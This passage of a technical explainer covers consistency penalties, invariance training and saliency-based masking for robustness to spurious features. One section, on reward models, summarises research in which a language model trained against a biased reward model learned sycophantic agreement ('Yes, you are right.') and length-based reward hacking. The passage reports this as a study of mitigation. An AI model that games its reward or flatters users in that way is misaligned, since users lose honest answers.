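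A ramp-up is less useful when the early targets are good enough. Tirsgaard and colleagues saw no benefit from one. They argue that the average of several networks is a useful target as soon as the networks do better than chance, and that mistakes are less likely to persist because the average keeps changing during training.

### Confidence as an automatic weight

A confidence threshold has much the same effect as a ramp-up. FixMatch skips unlabelled images whose predictions fall below the threshold but still divides the total loss by the number of all unlabelled images. If 20% of the images pass, a nominal weight of 1 acts like a weight of 0.2 on the average loss of the accepted images. As the model's confidence increases, more images pass and the effective weight rises. Sohn and colleagues found that they did not need a separate ramp-up.

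*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) justifies the confidence threshold by bounding how often the clean and perturbed predictions disagree. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the error rates on clean and perturbed images. Keeping only confident images is meant to make the clean error rate small, so that training can concentrate on the perturbed one. If the model is overconfident, however, the effective weight rises before the targets are accurate enough to justify it.

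A smoother alternative is to give each prediction its own weight. Liu and colleagues do this for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel:

weight = 1 − (uncertainty of this voxel) / (total uncertainty of all voxels).

As written, however, this formula gives all voxels nearly the same weight. Training uses blocks of about a million voxels from the heart scans, so each voxel contributes only a tiny share of the total uncertainty. Even if 1,000 voxels shared all the uncertainty equally, each would still have a weight of 0.999. Dividing instead by the largest possible uncertainty of a single voxel would give the weights a useful range.

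### Balancing and adaptive tuning

Another approach is to choose λ so that the weighted penalty and the task loss have similar sizes. For the dog photograph, the task loss was 0.051 and the KL divergence 0.333, so λ = 0.15 would make them equal. This is a reasonable starting point, but the size of a loss is an imperfect guide to its effect on training. With a fixed clean target, cross-entropy trains the model exactly as KL divergence does, but its value here is 0.531, so the same method would give λ = 0.10. Comparing the sizes of the penalty and task-loss gradients avoids this problem.

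Rebalancing λ at every step is riskier, because the penalty shrinks as the predictions come to agree and the rule raises λ to compensate. The weight on agreement then keeps growing, even if the model is collapsing to a constant prediction.

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, derive a weight for pseudo-labels from a fixed teacher instead of searching for one. Each update follows the gradient

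g(labels) + λ · [ g(pseudo-labels, unlabelled data) − g(pseudo-labels, labelled data) ].

The teacher makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of data, so the bracket averages to zero and λ changes only how noisy the gradient is. Their bound on this noise is lowest at

λ* = 1/(1 + r) · σ² / (σ² + σₑ²),

where r is the number of labelled examples divided by the number of unlabelled ones, σ² is the variance of the gradient across labelled examples, and σₑ² is the variance that the teacher's errors cause. With ten unlabelled examples for each labelled one, a perfect teacher gets a weight of 0.91. If σₑ² equals σ², the weight falls to 0.45, and if it is nine times as large, to 0.09.

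Neither variance is known in advance, so the algorithm adjusts λ after every training step in the direction that makes the combined gradient smaller. In a test on artificial data, this did about as well as the best fixed weight, whether the teacher was accurate or not. But the method assumes that labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. Although it can detect a poor teacher, it cannot detect a feature whose relation to the answer will reverse after training.

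### When the weight is not a trade-off

In some problems, the task loss and the penalty have the same best solution. In the two-feature example, this would happen if a₂ were zero, since w₂ = 0 would then be best for every λ.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, describe a more useful case. Their networks estimate the unknown parameters θ of a scientific model from observed data x. The correct answer is the *posterior*, the probability of each θ given the data. By Bayes' rule,

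p(x) = p(x | θ) · p(θ) / p(θ | x),

and the left-hand side does not depend on θ. The right-hand side must therefore have the same value for every θ, and the penalty measures how much it varies when the network's estimate replaces the true posterior.

Suppose θ has two equally likely values, under which the observed data have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The correct posterior is (0.8, 0.2), and the right-hand side is 0.5 for both values (0.4/0.8 and 0.1/0.2). If the network estimates (0.6, 0.4), the right-hand side is 0.67 for the first value and 0.25 for the second. Because these results differ, we can tell that the estimate is wrong without a label.

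Only the correct posterior makes the penalty zero, so the weight λ affects how training proceeds but not which solution is best. Mishra and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for simple problems. For harder ones, where early estimates can make training unstable, they keep λ at zero at first, then raise it steadily to 1.

This guarantee requires a known formula for p(x | θ), the probability of the data given the parameters. If a second network has to learn this probability, the two networks can satisfy the penalty with useless answers, for example by treating the data as uninformative. Ordinary consistency penalties also lack this guarantee, because a constant prediction always satisfies them.

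### A procedure for choosing the weight

For an ordinary consistency penalty, the following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Have people label a sample of perturbed inputs. If the right answer often changes, weaken the perturbation before tuning λ.
2. Write out the full loss, including the distance measure, how it is averaged, and which prediction is fixed.
3. Set aside labelled examples from the conditions the model will face, separate from the final test data. If none exist, fix λ in advance and report results for several values.
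4. Try widely spaced weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, with several runs each. Include a run that trains on the perturbed inputs with their labels but without the penalty.
5. Among the weights whose results are too close to separate, choose the smallest. Add a ramp-up if early training is unstable.

The number of held-out examples limits how precisely one can tune the penalty weight. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 examples and 1.3 points with 1,000. Testing every weight on the same examples makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but 100 examples are rarely enough to distinguish weights whose accuracies differ by one point.

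A weight is probably too low if the clean and perturbed predictions differ as much on held-out inputs as they do without the penalty, or if tripling the weight changes nothing. It is probably too high if the task loss on the training data stays well above its level without the penalty, or if clean accuracy falls with no gain under the expected conditions. If predictions for unrelated inputs become more alike along with those for perturbed copies, the model is moving towards giving the same answer for every input.

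## When does invariance make a model rely on stable features?

Raising the weight λ makes a model less sensitive to whatever the training perturbations change. Whether it then relies on stable features depends on what those perturbations change and what they leave alone. We can state the requirements exactly using causal models, which specify which features produce which others.

### Core and style features

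*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) divides the features behind an image into *core* features, which are stable, and *style* features, such as lighting, image quality or posture, which can change between settings. A style feature is spurious if it happens to predict the label in the training data.

The method does not require anyone to know what the style features are. Instead, it uses training images that show the same object, such as several photographs of one person. Images with the same class and the same identity form a group. The causal model assumes that class and identity fully determine the core features, so any difference between predictions within a group must come from style. The penalty is the average variance of the prediction within groups:

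C = (1/m) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_i ( f(x_i) − μ_j )².

Here m is the number of groups, n_j is the number of images in group j, the inner sum runs over those images, and μ_j is their average prediction. For classifiers, f is usually the logit. An unpaired image forms a group of one and adds nothing to the penalty. For a pair of images, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two predictions, so pairing a photograph with a perturbed copy gives an ordinary consistency penalty. Grouping real photographs of the same object extends the method to changes that are hard to program, such as a new pose.

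A linear model shows why this can work. Suppose a logistic regression has weights θ, and style affects the image linearly through a matrix W. Changing the style by δ then changes the model's score by θᵀWδ. If style has covariance Σ within a group, the score's variance within that group is θᵀWΣWᵀθ. When style varies in every direction, this variance is zero only if θᵀW = 0, in which case no change in style, however large, can affect the score.

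Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited λ and a growing amount of data, the penalised classifier reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large style shifts, while ordinary training has infinite worst-case loss. The theorem assumes linearity, style that varies in every direction, and enough grouped images to reveal this variation.

A second theorem covers small shifts and a finite penalty weight λ, with the standard deviation of the loss within groups as the penalty. With λ = √ξ, the penalised loss approximates the worst-case loss over all style shifts of size up to ξ. Here ξ is a squared distance, measured relative to the normal variation of style within groups, so protecting against shifts of half a standard deviation requires λ = 0.5. As in the shrinkage example in the previous section, choosing λ means guessing how much conditions will change.

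### Two experiments

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network on 20,000 photographs of faces to detect glasses. They compressed the photographs of people wearing glasses more heavily than the others, a change people can barely see. The network's error was 2% on new photographs with the same pattern, but it rose to 65% when they compressed the photographs of people without glasses instead.

They then added the penalty, using groups of photographs of the same person wearing glasses. The error on the reversed photographs fell to 28%, but the error on photographs like the training data rose to 13%. Pairing each photograph with a recompressed copy of itself worked better, lowering the error on the reversed photographs to 13%. Each copy differed from its original only in compression, whereas two photographs of one person differ in many ways.

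Adding the recompressed copies to the training set without the penalty did not help. All the copies showed glasses and had low quality, so the spurious correlation remained. The benefit here came from the information about which images belonged together.

In the second experiment, the network classified drawings of stick figures as adults or children. Height was the core feature. In training, children tended to move a lot and adults to stand still. An ordinary network had an error of 3% on similar drawings and 41% when the adults moved more. The penalised network had errors of 4% and 9%, with only 50 pairs among 20,000 drawings showing the same figure in different positions.

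### Three conditions

The linear example also shows that the perturbation must change the spurious feature. If a style feature is constant within every group, it adds nothing to the variance, and the penalty places no limit on its weight. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested this kind of case with Inception V3, an image network whose earlier training had made it invariant to a range of standard image changes. They used its features to classify people as men or women, with training data in which the people wearing glasses were mostly men. The error was 5.5% on similar photographs and 30.3% when only the women wore glasses, so invariance to the standard changes had not stopped the model from relying on glasses. Grouping photographs by person lowered the second error to 21.7%.

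Second, the perturbation must leave the stable features intact. If they also vary within a group, the penalty reduces the model's reliance on them too. In the same task, with a smaller network, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen put all the men in one group and all the women in another, but this did not improve accuracy on the reversed photographs. This is probably because different people differ in far more than style, so the penalty no longer targeted only the features that should not matter.

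Third, the perturbations must cover the variation that will occur in use. If small changes in brightness don't affect a linear model's output, large ones don't either, but this need not hold for a neural network. Suppose one of the network's units outputs zero up to a brightness of 120, and its output then rises by one for each additional unit of brightness. If the grouped images have brightness levels between 80 and 120, the unit adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its weight. At a brightness of 160 it outputs 40, which may be enough to change the prediction.

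Checking these conditions requires knowledge of the task or examples from the new setting.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal without reference to a particular perturbation. Let Z be a property that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

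f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For a film review, X(z) and X(z′) might express the same opinion in formal and informal language. Datasets often lack such pairs but may still record Z for each example. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out which properties an invariant predictor must have on data without these pairs. The properties depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

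In a photograph of an animal, the label causes the input, because the animal determines what the camera records. An invariant prediction must then be independent of Z *within each class*. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels, and 90% of the cows but only 10% of the camels stand in pasture. A perfect classifier predicts "cow" for 90% of the pasture pictures and 10% of the others. A penalty on the difference between these rates would therefore penalise correct predictions. Within each class, however, the predictions are the same in both settings, so a penalty that compares predictions only within each class is zero.

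When people vote on whether a review is helpful, the input causes the label, because they read the text before they vote. If the correlation between Z and the label comes from a common cause, an invariant prediction must be independent of Z *overall*. For example, let Z be whether a review is enthusiastic. Suppose half the reviews are informative and, independently, half are about popular books. Readers vote a review helpful if it is informative or the book is popular, and only reviews of popular books are enthusiastic, as all of them are. A model that detects only whether a review is informative gives the same average score to enthusiastic and unenthusiastic reviews. But among the helpful reviews, only half of the enthusiastic ones are informative, while all of the unenthusiastic ones are, so a penalty within each class would penalise this model even though it ignores enthusiasm.

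Text experiments by Veitch and colleagues show that the wrong penalty can do harm. Even the right penalty enforces only a necessary condition for invariance to Z, since predictions can have the same distribution for two values of Z while individual predictions still change with Z. Veitch and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, the best invariant predictor in the training data remains the best invariant predictor after a shift to a new setting. However, a predictor that uses Z may do better in a particular setting.

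### Several environments instead of perturbations

*Invariant risk minimisation* requires neither pairs nor a record of the spurious feature. It uses data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or websites. Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced it, look for a representation of the input for which one final classifier is optimal in every environment. This is hard to compute, so in practice researchers minimise

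Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · ( slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1 )² ].

Here R_e is the task loss in environment e, f gives the model's logits, and w is a scale factor. The slope is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose there are two equally large environments. Feature A indicates the correct one of two answers 80% of the time in both, while feature B does so 70% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. On the combined data, each indicates the correct answer 80% of the time, so a model that can use only one fits the data equally well with either. It gives the indicated answer a probability of 80%, or a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. If the model uses A, the slopes are zero in both environments. If it uses B, they are 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 and 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139, so the penalty is 0.038 before weighting.

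This method can find a spurious feature that nobody has identified, but only if the feature's relation to the label differs between environments. A consistency penalty doesn't need this difference. In the glasses experiment, the penalty worked even though the correlation with compression held throughout the training set.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested invariant risk minimisation on text, using percentages similar to those in this example. They inserted artificial words that matched the label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. They also corrupted 20% of the labels, so the genuine text did not perfectly predict the label. In the final test, the inserted words always pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

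| Task | Similar data, ordinary training | Similar data, invariant | Reversed data, ordinary training | Reversed data, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Topic of news articles | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Genre of films | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |

They also created spurious correlations through a common cause and through selective sampling. Across all nine combinations of task and mechanism, the method lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on similar data and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 on reversed data. When the two environments were identical, it behaved like ordinary training.

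Another test used real biographies, in which gender is correlated with profession. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy on data with the correlation reversed rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gains were smaller when the misleading words had a meaning of their own. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A weight of 10 reduced this drop to 14.6 points and slightly raised accuracy over all the test conditions, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A weight of 100 reduced the drop to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%.

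These results come from favourable conditions. Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments to expose the spurious feature and trained only a final linear layer on a fixed language model. They cite earlier benchmarks with naturally occurring environments in which the method had no consistent advantage. The method can also fail on simple images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical version on coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape was not. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the method did no better than ordinary training on digits whose colours depended on their class. Converting the digits to greyscale solved the problem completely, so removing the spurious feature may be the better choice when it is known and easy to remove.

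### Reward models

Developers also want some properties of a language model's response to have no effect on the score that a *reward model* gives it. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores. If people tend to prefer longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to this problem. It is hard to write a 50-word version of a 100-word response that is equally good in every other way, so instead of using pairs, they sort responses into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' score distributions. They measure these differences with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function from a chosen family.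 An unconditional version compares bins across all responses, and a conditional version compares them separately for preferred and rejected responses.

They tested the method on sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.67% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%. The penalty can therefore weaken a learned habit. But the users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the experiment does not test whether the model would correct a user who was wrong.

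The conditional version did not always work better. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify film reviews after linking positive reviews to one of three concepts: music, acting or comedy. The conditional penalty reduced the bias most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept was only 57.6%, compared with 88.0% with the unconditional penalty and 73.9% with the ordinary reward model.

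A longer response may be better because it contains more useful information. A penalty that forces the scores to have the same distribution at every length would then count against an accurate reward model, just as the wrong penalty counts against the perfect cow classifier.

### Excessive invariance

A model can also be invariant to changes that should alter its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that this happens even without a consistency penalty. They built a network that loses no information before its final step, which let them combine the logits of one image with the remaining information from another. The resulting images looked like the second image but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

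"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes excessive invariance to the cross-entropy loss, which does not reward a network for using additional features once a few are enough. In one experiment, each training image of a handwritten digit had an added pixel whose position identified the digit. A standard network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of images without the pixel, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit.

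Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the answer from the information the main classifier doesn't use, and trains the network to make this impossible. With the same network design, the error without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. This is almost the opposite of a consistency penalty, because it forces the model to use more of the features related to the class.

Consistency training can make the problem worse when its perturbations are large enough to change the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also edited 50 digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

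One model had a mathematical guarantee that no change of this size could lower its accuracy below 87%, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The guarantee was correct, but it covered accuracy measured against the original labels, even when an edit had changed the digit.

Adversarial training had a similar effect. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, an adversarially trained model agreed with people on none of the digits whose label had changed, while an undefended model agreed on 33%. The sample was small, since only 21 of the 100 automatically edited digits convinced at least 70% of people. But agreement also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained models against larger perturbations.

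No single limit on the size of a perturbation separates changes that alter an image's correct label from changes that don't. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird clearly visible. Finding a distance measure that always separates such cases is provably as hard as solving the classification task itself.

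They also explain why an excessively invariant model can still do well on ordinary test data. In this collection of digits, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and survives changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, but it is a poor definition of an 8. Training against large perturbations encourages a model to use whatever features survive them, including spurious ones. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the models' labels match people's more often, but the models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

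### The cost of discarding unstable features

Even a well-chosen invariance increases error on normal data if the feature it removes is still useful there. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained networks to distinguish elephants from horses, and gave one of them a penalty that used greyscale copies of elephant pictures to make it ignore colour. The network without the penalty had an error of 24% on normal pictures and about 52% when the horses were grey and the elephants reddish brown. The penalised network had an error of 30% on both.

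Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, turn this cost into a general argument. Let X_s be the stable inputs, X_u the unstable ones and Y the answer. If X_u contains information about Y that X_s lacks, then in every environment e

H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the inputs are known. A model that uses only stable inputs therefore cannot match the best model that uses both.

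However, the best model may differ between environments. Suppose a stable feature is right 80% of the time and an unstable one 90% of the time, with independent errors. The best model using both follows the unstable feature whenever they disagree, so its accuracy is 90%, compared with 80% for the stable feature alone. If the unstable feature is right only 10% of the time in a new environment, a model adjusted for this change can reverse the feature and still reach 90%, but the original model will fall to 10%. The inequality shows that unstable features contain useful information, but it does not guarantee that a model can use it safely in a new environment.

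Diaz and colleagues propose a compromise called *MaskGen* for outlining organs and other structures in three-dimensional medical scans. A fixed network, pretrained on synthetic scans, extracts features that change little between types of scanner. MaskGen gives a second network both these features and the original scan. During training, MaskGen randomly blanks some of that network's input channels so that it cannot rely on the original scan alone. MaskGen uses only the task loss, with no consistency penalty.

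The table gives validation Dice scores (%) for different inputs. For the last column, each channel is blanked with a probability of 50%.

| Dataset | Stable features only | Both, no masking | Both, 50% masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
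| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Adding the original scan without masking lowered the average score from 59.7% to 59.0%. With masking, the average rose to 62.7%, and scores on five of the six datasets were higher than with stable features alone. The original scan therefore helped only when training prevented the network from depending on it too heavily.

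MaskGen averaged 59.7% on the final test data, compared with 48.8% for ordinary training on the scans and 58.0% for the strongest competing method, which relies on extreme augmentation. The competing method did better on the abdominal scans from a new imaging phase, scoring 50.3% to MaskGen's 46.0%. MaskGen's advantage was much larger with only five labelled patients for training. In that setting, it scored 53.4% on abdominal organs, while the next-best method scored 37.8% and ordinary training 5.4%.

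## How do methods that remove parts of the input work?

MaskGen blanks channels at random. Other methods use the model's own gradients, a second network or a stronger model to choose what to remove from each input.

### Saliency guided training

A *saliency map* scores each part of an input by its influence on the prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input. These maps are often noisy, with high scores scattered across the background. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, tried to fix this by changing how the model is trained instead of how the map is drawn. They reasoned that irrelevant features should have gradients near zero. For each input x with correct label y, their training program does the following:

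1. Run the model on x and compute the gradient of its output with respect to each feature.
2. Replace the k features with the lowest gradients. This gives a masked input x̃.
3. Run the model on x̃ and compute the loss, −ln p_y(x) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)).
4. Update the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

The program repeats all four steps for every batch, so the ranking of features changes as the model learns. The formula has no stop-gradient, so the penalty's gradient flows through both predictions. A weight of λ = 1 worked well in every experiment.

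The second step needs to sort gradients by absolute value, because the stated aim is to remove features with gradients near zero. As printed, the algorithm sorts the gradients from smallest to largest, which would first remove the features with the most negative gradients, even though strongly negative gradients mark influential features.

What replaces a feature depends on the type of data:

- In images, a random value from the range of the pixel's colour channel.
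- In time series, a random value from the feature's range.
- In text, the previous word with a high gradient. If "dull" and "slow" have high gradients, "dull and slow" becomes "dull dull slow".

For text, Ismail and colleagues replaced the masked words with repeats of the influential words, which kept the sentence at its original length. They also tried deleting the masked words or replacing them with random words or placeholder tokens, but repeating the influential words worked best. They masked half of the features in images and between 60% and 80% of the words in text.

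Saliency guided training is slower than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took about 118 passes through the data at 24 seconds each, or 47 minutes. Saliency guided training took about 124 passes at 75 seconds each, or 155 minutes, and needed twice the memory. Using it only to fine-tune a trained network reduced the number of guided passes to 70.

Accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 88.9% to 89.8% on film reviews.

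### Results on text

To test the saliency maps on text, Ismail and colleagues used two measures of faithfulness. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let R be the words that the map scores highest. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone).

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 90% on a full review, 60% without the highlighted words and 88% on the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted words are removed, here 0.30, and a high value is good because it means the prediction depended on them. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, here 0.02, and a low value is good because it means they were nearly enough. Ismail and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

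The table gives results for three tasks: classifying film reviews, checking claims against a text (FEVER) and judging how two sentences are logically related (e-SNLI). The maps use plain gradients, and the random columns show the results when every word gets a random score.

| Measure and task | Ordinary training | Saliency guided | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, film reviews | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
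| Comprehensiveness, FEVER | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| Sufficiency, film reviews | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| Sufficiency, FEVER | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Sufficiency, e-SNLI | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

The method clearly helped on film reviews, including with *integrated gradients*, a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. With integrated gradients, comprehensiveness rose from 0.265 to 0.306 and sufficiency improved from 0.054 to 0.002. Some of the improvement in sufficiency is unsurprising, because the training data included reviews reduced to their most influential words.

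On FEVER the changes were tiny, and removing the highlighted words barely affected the predictions under either kind of training. On both FEVER and e-SNLI, randomly chosen words had better sufficiency than the words with the highest gradients. Sentence length may partly explain this on e-SNLI, where the average input has only 16 words, so the top 1% or 5% is less than one word, too little to support any prediction.

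### Results on images and time series

On handwritten digits, Ismail and colleagues replaced the pixels with the highest scores in the saliency map with the black background and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A faster fall suggests that the model needed those pixels. The area under the accuracy curve dropped from 3,360 with ordinary training to 1,818 with saliency guided training, and to 2,259 when they used saliency guided training only for fine-tuning.

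The time-series experiments used ten artificial datasets in which the informative inputs were known, so a saliency map could be scored on precision (the share of highlighted inputs that were informative) and recall (the share of informative inputs that were highlighted). The table gives average scores for integrated gradients, minus the scores of a random map. The last column counts improvements across six saliency methods and both measures.

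| Network | Precision, ordinary | Precision, guided | Recall, ordinary | Recall, guided | Improved, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 | 8 |
| LSTM with input attention | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 | 12 |
| Convolutional | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 11 |
| Transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 3 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time. With ordinary training, its saliency maps gave the highest scores to the latest time steps regardless of where the signal was, and saliency guided training removed this bias. Convolutional networks also improved on average, but not on every dataset. On one of the ten datasets, the precision of their integrated-gradient maps fell from 0.180 to 0.114.

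The transformer's saliency maps got worse in nine of the twelve comparisons. This exception matters because transformers are the standard design for language models. Ismail and colleagues write that the method improved the transformer's recall but not its precision, yet in their averages recall fell for four of the six saliency methods. All the networks classified at least 99% of the test series correctly under both kinds of training, so the change in the maps could not be detected from accuracy.

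The share of features to mask is also hard to set in advance. Ismail and colleagues suggest the right share depends on how much irrelevant information an input contains. But on one dataset, where 9% of the inputs carried the signal, they masked 5% for the LSTMs, 70% for the transformer and 80% for the convolutional network.

### The circularity problem

Saliency guided training uses the model's own gradients to select which features to mask as irrelevant. If the model already relies on a spurious feature, that feature has a large gradient and stays in the masked input. The penalty then trains the model to keep its prediction the same when the features it uses less are removed, and these may include the stable ones.

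The two-feature model from earlier shows the effect. Let x₁ be the grass, with a weight of 2, and x₂ the animal's shape, with a weight of 1. For a cow in a pasture, both features equal 1 and the model gives "cow" a probability of 95.3%. The shape has the smaller gradient, so the program masks it, here by setting it to zero. With λ = 1, the loss has the following gradients, and training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient.

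| | Weight on grass | Weight on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Consistency penalty | −0.027 | 0.045 |
| Total | −0.074 | −0.002 |

The task loss alone would raise both weights equally. The penalty raises the weight on grass further and almost cancels the increase for shape, so on this photograph the weight on grass grows about 33 times as fast as the weight on shape. The gap between them widens, and the program will mask the shape again next time. A stop-gradient on the clean prediction would not help, because the penalty would still raise only the weight on grass.

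Photographs of cows on beaches would discourage the model from relying on grass to recognise cows, but only through the task loss. If the training data contain few such photographs, the consistency penalty strengthens the model's reliance on whichever feature it learned first. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) note in *MaskTune* that this feature is often spurious, since the colour of grass is simpler to learn than the appearance of a cow.

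The same mechanism is useful when the model already relies mainly on stable features, because it then suppresses distractions. Ismail and colleagues show image maps that mostly highlight the object instead of the background, as one would expect in that case. They did not test the method on data with a known spurious feature.

A gradient can also fail to show which features the model uses. If a unit in the network outputs the smaller of x and 1, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, yet removing x by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The program may then mask a feature that the prediction depends on, and the penalty will train the model to rely on that feature less.

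### Adding attacks to the masked image

An adversarial perturbation mostly affects the features with large gradients, which saliency guided training leaves alone. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, therefore combined the two. They mask the lowest-ranked features of a chest X-ray, add a perturbation δ that increases the classification loss, and train with

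total loss = −ln p_y(x) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃ + δ)).

Unlike Ismail and colleagues, they sort by signed gradient, arguing that regions with strongly negative gradients may be background objects that mislead the model.

They trained networks to detect COVID-19 and tested them on scans from the same collection and on an external set. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the network scores a random positive scan above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

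| Training | Same collection | External scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Attacks, no masking | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Attacks, 5% masked | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Attacks, 10% masked | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Attacks, 15% masked | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Attacks, 20% masked | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The best combination raised the external score from 0.75 to 0.82, but attacks alone raised it to 0.81. Three of the four amounts of masking gave a lower external score than attacks alone. On familiar scans, masking consistently recovered most of the performance lost to attacks. Without attacks, saliency-guided training averaged 0.79 over the two test sets, compared with 0.78 for ordinary training.

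The external test was also easier, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Its negative scans came from healthy people, while the negative scans in the first collection could show other lung diseases. Its positive scans came from online sources and its negative scans from a single hospital, so a network could score well by recognising where a scan came from, which is the kind of shortcut the method is meant to remove.

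### MaskTune

MaskTune, a method by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, does the opposite of saliency guided training and masks the features that the model uses most. A network is first trained in the ordinary way. A saliency method called xGradCAM then locates the regions of each training image that contribute most to the predicted class. MaskTune blanks every region whose score is more than two standard deviations above the image's average, and fine-tunes the network on the masked images with their correct labels.

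MaskTune has no consistency penalty. In the two-feature model, it would mask the grass and train on the label "cow". The gradient would be zero for the weight on grass and −0.269 for the weight on shape, so only the reliance on shape would grow. Using the label also avoids copying a wrong prediction from the original image. The modified FixMatch described earlier, which blanks out the most influential region of an unlabelled image, has to use a pseudo-label instead.

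Fine-tuning makes one pass through the data at a low learning rate. With more passes or a higher rate, the network lost the useful features it had already learned.

In one test, a network had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training data, a small blue square appeared on 99% of the images in the first group and 1% of those in the second, so a classifier that used only the square would score 99%. In the biased test set, all the images in the second group had the square and none in the first did, so that classifier would get every image wrong. MaskTune did much better than ordinary training on this set and on digits without squares. It also did better than a version that masked random regions, so the choice of region mattered.

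MaskTune masks features whether or not they are spurious. If a network already recognises cows by their heads, MaskTune hides the heads, and the network may learn to use the grass as well. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept this because they expect a model that uses many features, some of them spurious, to perform better when a few are missing.

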